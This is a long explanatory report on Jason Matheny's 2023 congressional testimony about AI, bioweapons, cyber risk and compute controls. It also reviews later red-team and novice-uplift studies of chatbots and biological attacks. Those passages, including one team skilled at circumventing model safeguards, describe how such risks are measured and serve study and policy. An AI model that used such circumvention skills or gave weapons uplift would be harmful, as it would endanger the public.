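# Jason Matheny's testimony to Congress on AI and national security

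## Who is Jason Matheny, and how did Matheny come to advise Congress on AI?

Jason Matheny is an American economist and technologist. Since July 2022 he has led RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Between March and June 2023 he testified before three committees of Congress on artificial intelligence and national security. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and members of both parties wanted to know what systems like it might mean for weapons, competition with China and regulation. Matheny told them that advanced AI could help hostile states and individuals make biological and cyber weapons. He urged the government to track the chips behind the most capable systems, require companies to report on those systems, and find reliable ways to test them. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included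 a similar reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most of these proposals depend on computing power, or compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they perform. A company produces a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs improve. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, have generally come from the largest runs. This is one reason for the interest in chips. Chips are also physical objects, few firms can make the best ones, and a buyer of tens of thousands is easy to notice, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

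### From public health to intelligence research

Matheny came to AI through his work on infectious disease. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from his first summer at RAND, he went to college in Chicago hoping to become an architect. He turned to public health after reading in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year were dying of diseases that vaccines could prevent. Some years later, while working on HIV prevention in India, he learned that researchers had built the polio virus from scratch in a laboratory. Several of his colleagues had worked on the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it now seemed that someone would eventually be able to rebuild that virus too. Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall agreed to meet him, which led to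 Matheny's work in national security.

He then joined IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. He first worked there on detecting biological weapons. Later he ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events. He became IARPA's director in 2015 and also served as an assistant director of national intelligence.

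Matheny's worry about engineered pathogens, which he raised in the 2023 testimony, therefore predates modern chatbots by many years. In the 2022 profile, he put the cost of synthesizing a virus from scratch at $100,000 and the cost of developing a vaccine at more than $1 billion. That comparison did not involve AI, which he later said gave attackers another way to get ahead.

In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it on AI and defense. In April 2023 another witness told senators that the commission had warned in 2021 that China would overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued.

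### CSET and the testimony of 2020

Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in early 2019, with Matheny as founding director. CSET was created to study the security implications of new technologies, especially AI, and to bring the results to policymakers. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided the founding grant of $55 million over five years.

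Much of CSET's early research dealt with skilled people and with chips, and Matheny discussed both in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (2020), his testimony to the House Budget Committee on 10 September 2020. He cited a 2019 CSET paper for the finding that over half of the computer scientists with master's degrees or doctorates working in the United States were born abroad, and concluded that the country should make permanent residency quicker and easier to get for scientists and engineers. He used another CSET paper to argue for alliances, since the United States funds 28 percent of the world's research and development alone but more than half together with its allies.

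The work on chips had the most lasting influence. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn published a paper with CSET and the Brookings Institution on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Their argument starts with the highly specialized equipment that factories need to make leading-edge chips. Matheny told the committee that the United States and its allies produce more than 90 percent of this equipment. If those countries agree on export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government license for them, China cannot easily build its own advanced factories and has to keep buying the chips. The controls must be multilateral, because a single country that stops selling may lose the business to an ally's firm. Matheny endorsed such controls, along with subsidies for chip factories in the United States.

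Matheny had already raised several of his 2023 ideas. He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to have the resources to lead work on AI testing. This work would include a national "test bed", a shared digital platform with datasets, code and environments for trying out AI systems. He listed safety and security among the research areas that private firms were likely to neglect and the government should fund.

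The tone, however, was optimistic. Matheny quoted the economist Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. He expected workers to adapt, as they had to earlier technologies, and described the AI policies of the Obama and Trump administrations as more alike than different. In his written statement, he neither warned that AI could help anyone build a weapon nor called for regulating AI companies. In 2020 he was concerned that smaller businesses had too little computing power, and he suggested that the government buy cloud computing credits and distribute them through grants and contracts. By 2023 he was asking Congress to consider tracking where the most powerful chips go and what their owners do with them.

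The difference is partly because the 2020 hearing was about jobs and recovery from the pandemic, and witnesses address what the committee asks about. The technology had also changed. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, and a rule aimed at the largest training runs would have had few obvious targets.

### RAND, and what a witness does

Matheny left Georgetown for the White House in 2021. He held three posts there, according to a biography from ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland: deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He stayed about a year. RAND (2022) announced on 7 June 2022 that he would become its sixth president and CEO on 5 July, after a search that considered nearly 200 people. He was still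 in the post in July 2026, when RAND last revised parts of its *Leadership* page, and there has been no public sign of a successor since.

RAND dates from the late 1940s and is based in Santa Monica, California. It is not a government agency, but it runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are private research groups that work for a government department under long-term agreements. The four centers serve the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security. The Senate committees on homeland security and the armed services, which Matheny addressed in 2023, therefore oversee departments that pay RAND for research. RAND also takes money from private donors, which later drew criticism. By 2026 its division for global and emerging risks included a Center for AI, Security, and Technology and a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial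 General Intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

A congressional witness submits a written statement, which the committee prints, and then delivers a version aloud, usually in about five minutes. Members take turns asking questions and may send more after the hearing, which the witness answers in writing. These written answers can be longer than the original statement. In the printed record of the June hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Matheny's written statement takes up about five pages and the section for his post-hearing answers takes up about eleven.

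Matheny's written and spoken testimony can also differ. In his statement for the March hearing, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) recommended bringing private-sector AI experts into government through short-term and part-time appointments. When he read this recommendation aloud, he added "with appropriate checks on conflicts of interest".

Matheny's testimony was his own opinion, not the position of RAND or the sponsors of its research, as a footnote to the March statement makes explicit. A second footnote distinguishes testimony from RAND's research publications, which go through a formal quality review. Both points affect how much weight the recommendations deserve. The March statement cites one RAND study, on military uses of AI, but no source for its claims about biological and cyber weapons, which rested on Matheny's experience and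 reputation.

### The hearings of 2023

Matheny first appeared before Congress that year on 28 February 2023, before the three appearances this account follows. He joined the heads of other research organizations at an open panel of the House Intelligence Committee, as RAND (2023) reported. He treated synthetic biology and AI as separate threats, listing new viruses under the first and cyber weapons and disinformation under the second. Eight days later, before the Senate, he included the design of advanced biological weapons among the applications of AI itself. He repeated much else almost word for word, including his reasons why the government struggles to keep up: companies outside the national security system drive the technology, it moves faster than policy, the expertise is in the private sector, and few outward signs distinguish harmless from malicious use.

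| Date | Committee | Focus | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | How AI affects national security and US competitiveness | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University) |
| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | How the Defense Department can make AI progress strengthen national security instead of weakening it | Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) |
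| 22 June 2023 | House Science, Space, and Technology | How Congress can support AI innovation that serves the national interest | Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital), Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (CSET) |

Matheny testified alongside different kinds of witnesses at each hearing. In March the other two witnesses spoke mainly about automated decisions that affect people's rights. Givens described a Michigan system that wrongly classed up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent. In April Matheny sat beside executives of two defense technology firms, and Sankar urged the Pentagon to give soldiers AI as early as possible. Matheny spent much of his time on keeping advanced AI out of the wrong hands. He asked for reports on "large computing clusters, training runs, and trained models above a certain size", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's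 transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His 2020 statement doesn't contain that language. In June Matheny, who now ran another think tank, testified with Murdick, by then the head of CSET, which Matheny had founded.

The March hearing began with a dispute over a witness. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in for the committee's senior Republican, Rand Paul, had wanted the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson to testify by video. In the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johnson explained that Paul had asked him to step in only late the previous Thursday, and that he had then moved quickly to find a witness. He argued that the technology for remote testimony was available and that the Democratic chairman, Gary Peters of Michigan, should not vet the minority's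 choice. After reading out parts of Peterson's statement, which warned of deepfakes and Chinese-style surveillance, Johnson called the reasons for the refusal a pretext, said he suspected an ideological motive, and announced that "no Republicans will attend this hearing".

Peters denied blocking anyone. He said preparations had begun a month earlier and the Republicans had missed a Thursday deadline. His staff received Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on Friday, he said, two business days before the hearing. He added that for well over a year every witness had appeared in person, and staff from both parties had interviewed each one beforehand. He said Peterson was welcome on the same terms, at that hearing or a later one. Johnson said he would accept the offer of a later date.

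The two senators disagreed about whether the rule on personal attendance was the true reason for the refusal, and the exchange does not settle that. They did not really disagree about the timing, and Johnson himself called the circumstances "somewhat unusual".

Despite the boycott, the record lists Rick Scott of Florida as present alongside Johnson. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reported that few Republicans attended. Johnson is the only Republican listed as a speaker in the record's table of contents, so Matheny's eight recommendations, including that Congress consider a regulatory framework for AI, went on the record without Republican questioning. The lack of questions was an accident of procedure and doesn't indicate how the party viewed the recommendations. Two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Eric Schmitt, attended the April hearing, and a Republican, Frank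 Lucas, chaired the June hearing, where he called for safeguards "without overregulation".

After June 2023, other RAND staff took over this role. Jeff Alstott was the RAND witness before a Homeland Security subcommittee on 19 September 2023. A RAND (2026) list of testimony from June 2024 to April 2026 contains nothing by Matheny. It includes Jim Mitre's testimony on artificial general intelligence, given on 25 March 2025 to the Armed Services subcommittee that had heard Matheny two years earlier.

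## What dangers did Matheny describe, and what has the evidence shown since?

In the March 2023 statement, Matheny named three dangers from AI: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation, and the design of advanced biological weapons. He called them "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared".

He expected the government to struggle with all of them because private firms hold both the technology and the expertise, and because progress outpaces policy, as he had told the House Intelligence Committee eight days earlier. AI misuse also lacks what Matheny called "conventional intelligence signatures". A country enriching uranium needs large plants and unusual equipment, which satellites and customs records can reveal, but a team designing a poison on a computer looks much like a team designing a drug. An agency might miss the misuse, or see the harm but be unable to tell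 whether it was deliberate or who was responsible.

Matheny said the least about disinformation. When Senator Alex Padilla, a former elections administrator, raised it, Matheny answered that AI could greatly reduce the cost of propaganda and increase its scale and speed. He recommended watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI output, and research on forensic methods for detecting output from developers who don't add such marks.

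### The biological argument

Matheny described the biological danger at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, mostly in answers to its chairman, Gary Peters. He began by saying that AI can speed up other sciences. His example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biochemists had worked on that problem for decades, and solving it helps drug designers because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Matheny then argued that such tools could also help people develop new pathogens. He added that the most virulent or transmissible pathogens are artificial, not natural. If he was right, AI could help a state make a disease worse than any that has evolved.

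The first step is the strongest. The second is a larger inference than it appears, because how a pathogen spreads and how sick it makes people depend on much more than the shapes of its proteins. Matheny cited "a variety of research efforts" for the claim about artificial pathogens but named none.

As a remedy, Matheny proposed more spending on biosecurity and biodefense, the last of his eight recommended actions. He didn't specify an amount or a program. The proposal makes sense however dangerous AI turns out to be, because better detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines also help against natural diseases. It also addresses the imbalance he had described in 2022 between the low cost of making a virus and the high cost of developing a vaccine.

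When Peters also asked about China, Matheny replied that he was greatly concerned about countries like it, which he said had invested in biological weapons in the past and had "demonstrated an interest in ethnically targeted weapons". He feared that AI analysis of genetic data could help someone target a particular population with a pathogen. He gave the committee no evidence for either claim.

The US State Department's arms control compliance reports support the claim about past investment. The department has judged that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated it. China denies having had such a program. The evidence on ethnic weapons is much weaker. A 2017 textbook from China's National Defense University mentions "specific ethnic genetic attacks", which shows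 that military authors have thought about the idea but not that anyone is pursuing it. Such a weapon would also spare many of its intended victims and harm many other people, because most human genetic variation lies within populations and not between them.

### RAND's first experiment

Most experiments since 2023 have tested a narrower claim than Matheny's. In March 2023 he spoke mainly about states and about pathogens that don't yet exist. Researchers have mostly tested whether a chatbot helps people with little training plan an attack or produce a known virus, which is easier to measure.

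RAND ran one of the first such tests, after publishing a preliminary report in October 2023 on worrying answers from language models. Such answers matter only if an attacker couldn't easily find the same information elsewhere, so Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared the models' help with what attackers could find elsewhere. They used red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker.

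Twelve teams of three researchers each wrote an attack plan for one of four fictional groups, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. For each group, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score, √(B × O), so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology.

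Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. One model refused many detailed questions, and teams using the other seem to have lost time checking its answers.

Three extra teams showed how much the team members' knowledge and skills mattered. Two of the teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last out of fifteen even though both had a model. The third team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and produced the best plan. However, its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research, and its plan did not go through the formal scoring process that had lowered the other teams' marks.

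With only twelve teams, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The reported t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so only a difference of roughly a full point would have stood out from chance. The study also covered only the planning of an attack. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated the result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself. They wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful and advised monitoring later ones.

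Mouton and colleagues expected that carrying out a biological attack, including the laboratory work, would be more complex than planning it. The history of terrorism gives this view some support. In a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, they counted 36 that used biological weapons, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

### From plans to the laboratory

At the end of 2025, RAND published a paper with much more worrying findings. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed the idea that tacit knowledge, or skill gained only through practice, keeps the public safe. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from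 commercially made DNA. (The laboratory synthesis of poliovirus had first drawn Matheny to the subject.) They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

The two papers have different authors, test different models and measure different things, so RAND had not simply changed its mind. Brent and McKelvey looked at whether the advice was accurate, which doesn't settle whether a beginner could follow it. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which McKelvey co-authored, had already raised a similar alarm.

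Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half, chosen at random, could use leading mid-2025 models with some safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. Together, the tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

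With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. Other measures suggested a small benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory, equipment and materials that the trial supplied.

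These figures may overstate how much of a barrier practical skill is. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original count showed 56 people in the model group requesting the right pieces and only 12 completing the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on step. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people had attempted something that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on step could have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

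This reanalysis weakens the case that lack of practice will hold beginners back. But Rodriguez and colleagues checked only the newer models' answers, not how people would do with them, so it doesn't show that a 2026 model would have enabled the beginners to succeed. The timing also illustrates Matheny's point about speed. The models in the trial were more than six months old when the results came out, and the corrected interpretation took another nine months.

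Models already give novices a large benefit on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose somewhat less than fourfold. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the earlier null findings and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

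### Company and government findings in 2026

Anthropic's safety reports come closer to Matheny's original worry because they also cover new weapons. A model reaches the company's first threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having passed the first threshold but not the second. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated the later Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty.

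Matheny's fear of pathogens worse than natural ones corresponds to the second threshold, and there is little public evidence on it. The company is judging its own product, much as Matheny expected when he said that the private sector has the expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, highlighted how much the tests depend on human labor. The newest automated test for the second threshold that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

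The results for another company's model, Beam, look less alarming. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. But because everyone had a model, the trial cannot show whether either model was more useful than the internet.

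British officials have reported similarly mixed evidence. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found them better at biology questions but still weak at designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used in laboratories) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

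RAND's recent work suggests that the gap is narrowing. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many standard test questions no longer reveal much, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could begin to operate specialist biology software. This bears on Matheny's AlphaFold example, because such tools used to require a trained user. Experts still disagree about how worried to be. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international consensus statement that AI is lowering the expertise needed for misuse, while MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reported that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

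In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that there were five such cases and that no law required the company to act. Real cases like these are hard to interpret because work that could support weapons development does not prove intent, which is the ambiguity Matheny described. However, Anthropic could see what the scientists were asking, which an intelligence agency probably could not have done. Nobody else could have seen it either if the scientists had run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines.

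### Cyber weapons

Matheny told Senator Maggie Hassan in March 2023 that people were paying too little attention to language models' ability to write software. If the trend continued, he said, offensive abilities then limited to state programs could become available to many more actors with less technical skill. Defenders could use the same tools, for instance to spot an attack in progress instead of weeks later. When Hassan asked about such countermeasures, he predicted a "cat-and-mouse race" and said he didn't know whether defense would keep up. He advised the Department of Homeland Security to keep its cybersecurity strategies and red teams up to date with developments in AI. He sounded more worried in April, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that what kept him up at night was AI applied to "new cyber weapons and bioweapons for which we don't have reliable defenses". He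 thought the most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology, which is partly why he wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

AI models now have the hacking abilities he predicted. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking skill, so that they could use it to secure their own software. In June Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

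Matheny's prediction that these abilities would spread to many more actors is a separate question. A company can restrict how its own models are used. For example, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. But other developers can still build similar models without such restrictions. The selected organizations' head start therefore helps them only if they fix their software before attackers have a comparable model, so Matheny's uncertainty about defense was still reasonable in 2026.

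### The exchange on artificial general intelligence

Peters ended the March hearing by asking all three witnesses about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as human-like AI, and how likely it was in the near future. "I do not know," Matheny answered, calling it a really hard question. He said that whether AGI was near or far, it would be important to regulate AI with standards and independent tests, control where large amounts of computing power go, and increase policymakers' expertise.

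Alexandra Reeve Givens declined to estimate the likelihood and urged Congress to deal first with the harm AI was already doing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian went further and said that AGI did not keep him up at night. He worried about people going to jail because of a software error, whether the system was advanced or simple. He bet that more powerful systems would cause the same kinds of harm as existing ones, and that rules written for present problems could therefore be adapted.

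All three witnesses wanted better testing and more outside scrutiny, so they differed less on policy than on what worried them. Venkatasubramanian's emphasis on auditing for bias and error looks sound for systems that score job applicants or defendants, which can be unfair or wrong in familiar ways however advanced they are. It fits the cyber evidence of 2026 less well, because such an audit would not reveal that a model can write working exploits.

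## What did Matheny want done about chips and computing power?

Matheny made proposals for controlling computing power at all three hearings, and from April 2023 onward his written statements included numbers.

Matheny gave his reasons mostly in answers to questions. In April he compared AI to a stool whose three legs are data, algorithms and computing power, standing on a floor of talent, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. A government has little control over most of these, because people move, anyone can copy data, and researchers publish their algorithms. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, another witness, said that once academic papers describe an algorithm the "cat is out of the bag", and that guarding models only gains time.

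Chips are easier to control because few factories make them, but that concentration is also a danger. In June, Matheny told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee that the United States depended on Taiwan for 90 percent of its most advanced chips. He said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be an economic catastrophe, and he wanted Taiwan's defenses to be strong enough to deter one.

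### Tracking AI hardware

In March Matheny recommended that the government identify the high-performance hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, because thieves could steal it and adversaries could subvert it. In American law, critical infrastructure means systems, such as the power grid, whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The label mainly brings planning, security advice and shared information about threats. It doesn't oblige a chip's owner to tell anyone where the chip is, so Matheny added that the government should consider requirements for tracking where the hardware goes and "what it is being used for".

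Tracking how a chip is used is much harder than tracking where it is. Sales records, serial numbers and inspections can show a chip's location, but to learn what it is doing, someone has to examine its workload or trust the owner's account. In March, Matheny didn't say which chips he meant or who would keep the records, but his later proposals filled in some of the detail.

### What companies would have to report

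Matheny's April statement recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report the development or distribution of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct industrial production for national defense and lets the government demand information from industry. Matheny's examples of "large" were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and models with more than 100 billion parameters, any one of which would require a report. In June, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) kept the figures for chips and parameters but gave 10^26 "operations" for a training run, and it no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act.

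The change from 10^27 to 10^26 may reflect a change of units rather than a tenfold cut. Matheny didn't define a bit operation. If it means one arithmetic operation multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers involved, and the model trains on 16-bit numbers, as was common in 2023, then 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, which is close to the second figure. This is an inference that neither statement confirms, but the export rules of October 2022 already measured chips by multiplying their operations per second by bit length.

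The three triggers would apply to very different developers, according to a rough calculation made for this report. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would therefore do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second and need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips.

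Training a model at the trigger of 100 billion parameters would also take far fewer than 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Developers at the time commonly used 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would train on 2 × 10^12 tokens and need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The cluster of 1,000 chips could do that in five weeks.

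In June 2023 the operations trigger would probably have applied to nobody, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The parameter trigger would have applied to BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that a large group of researchers had trained on 384 chips. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that organized the project, praised BLOOM at the same hearing as an example of how openness makes AI safer. Since Matheny's proposal covered distribution as well as development, Hugging Face would have had to report it. The proposal therefore reached well beyond the richest companies, though that isn't necessarily a flaw, because filing a report is much less of a burden than waiting for permission.

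### From the executive order to state laws

Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff helped to draft, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the models' parameters, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 operations.

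The order's threshold for clusters was much higher than Matheny's, at 10^20 operations a second in a single data center, or roughly 100,000 chips like the H100. At 40 percent use, such a cluster could reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations, in about a month, so the order's thresholds are much more consistent with each other than Matheny's are. But the order would have missed clusters of several thousand chips, which can train a capable model.

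In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order's requirement into quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As of early December 2026, no general federal requirement to report training runs is known to have replaced it.

California brought back the threshold with different duties. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about a model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Matheny wanted the government to know when a company had begun a large training run or built a large cluster, but SB 53 doesn't require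 companies to report either. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, requiring companies to notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 operations.

| Proposal or law | Training run | Cluster | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 AI chips | 100 billion parameters |
| Matheny, June 2023 | 10^26 operations | 1,000 AI chips | 100 billion parameters |
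| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^20 operations a second | No separate trigger |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | None |

A common objection to these numbers is that training keeps getting more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held, a model that needed 10^26 operations in mid-2023 would need about 3 × 10^24 by the end of 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly that amount to train its V3 model, which was released in December 2024 and competed with the best American models at the time.

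One reply is that leading developers use their efficiency gains to build better models, so a fixed threshold continues to catch the newest and least understood systems. This is a fair defense of a rule about the frontier, but a weak one if the worry is that a particular ability, such as writing exploits, will spread to many more people, because developing that ability takes less computing power every year. Matheny's extra triggers would have helped here. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 2,048 chips, and either number would have required an American company to report the same project under his triggers, though not under the order or SB 53.

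### Screening the customers of cloud companies

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company, so a record of who bought them may not show who is training a model. Matheny proposed know-your-customer screening, which banks use against money laundering. A cloud company would have to verify a customer's identity before that customer trained a large model.

In April he proposed doing this through Defense Department contracts, and in June through federal contracts in general. The duty would cover all of a provider's customers, including those with no connection to the government. Matheny cited as a precedent the Common Rule, a set of federal protections for research participants that research contracts already impose. The approach needs no new law, and it could reach much of the market through a few contracts. Representative Zoe Lofgren noted in June that basically three large companies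 had the computing capacity for the biggest models. But the approach would not reach foreign cloud companies without such contracts, and a verified name may belong to a front company.

Matheny wanted AI developers to screen their customers too, and to meet security requirements to prevent theft. In April he told senators that the strongest argument for a pause in AI development was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity.

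In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Export controls mostly govern the movement of chips, so they don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

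### Export controls and chips that can be throttled

Matheny called for strong export controls on leading-edge AI chips and the equipment used to make them. When Senator Mike Rounds asked whether rivals would agree to pause AI development, Matheny said a verifiable agreement would be "close to impossible". He said the October 2022 export controls could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing.

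He also proposed a less noticed exception to this, under which the government would license chips for benign uses if someone could slow them down remotely. A foreign hospital or weather service could then buy good chips, and the seller or the government could slow them down if they turned up in a weapons laboratory. The exception fits CSET's earlier research on chips, which aimed to keep China buying from democracies, because a complete ban gives Chinese customers a strong reason to buy Chinese chips instead.

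The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the rules to cover those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The H200's processing performance, as the 2022 rules measured it, is more than three times the limit they set.

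Congress is now trying to set a firmer limit on chip sales to China. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than Nvidia's H200, for at least 18 months. The government would still consider H200 sales case by case. The package is also due to include the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones, and the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling.

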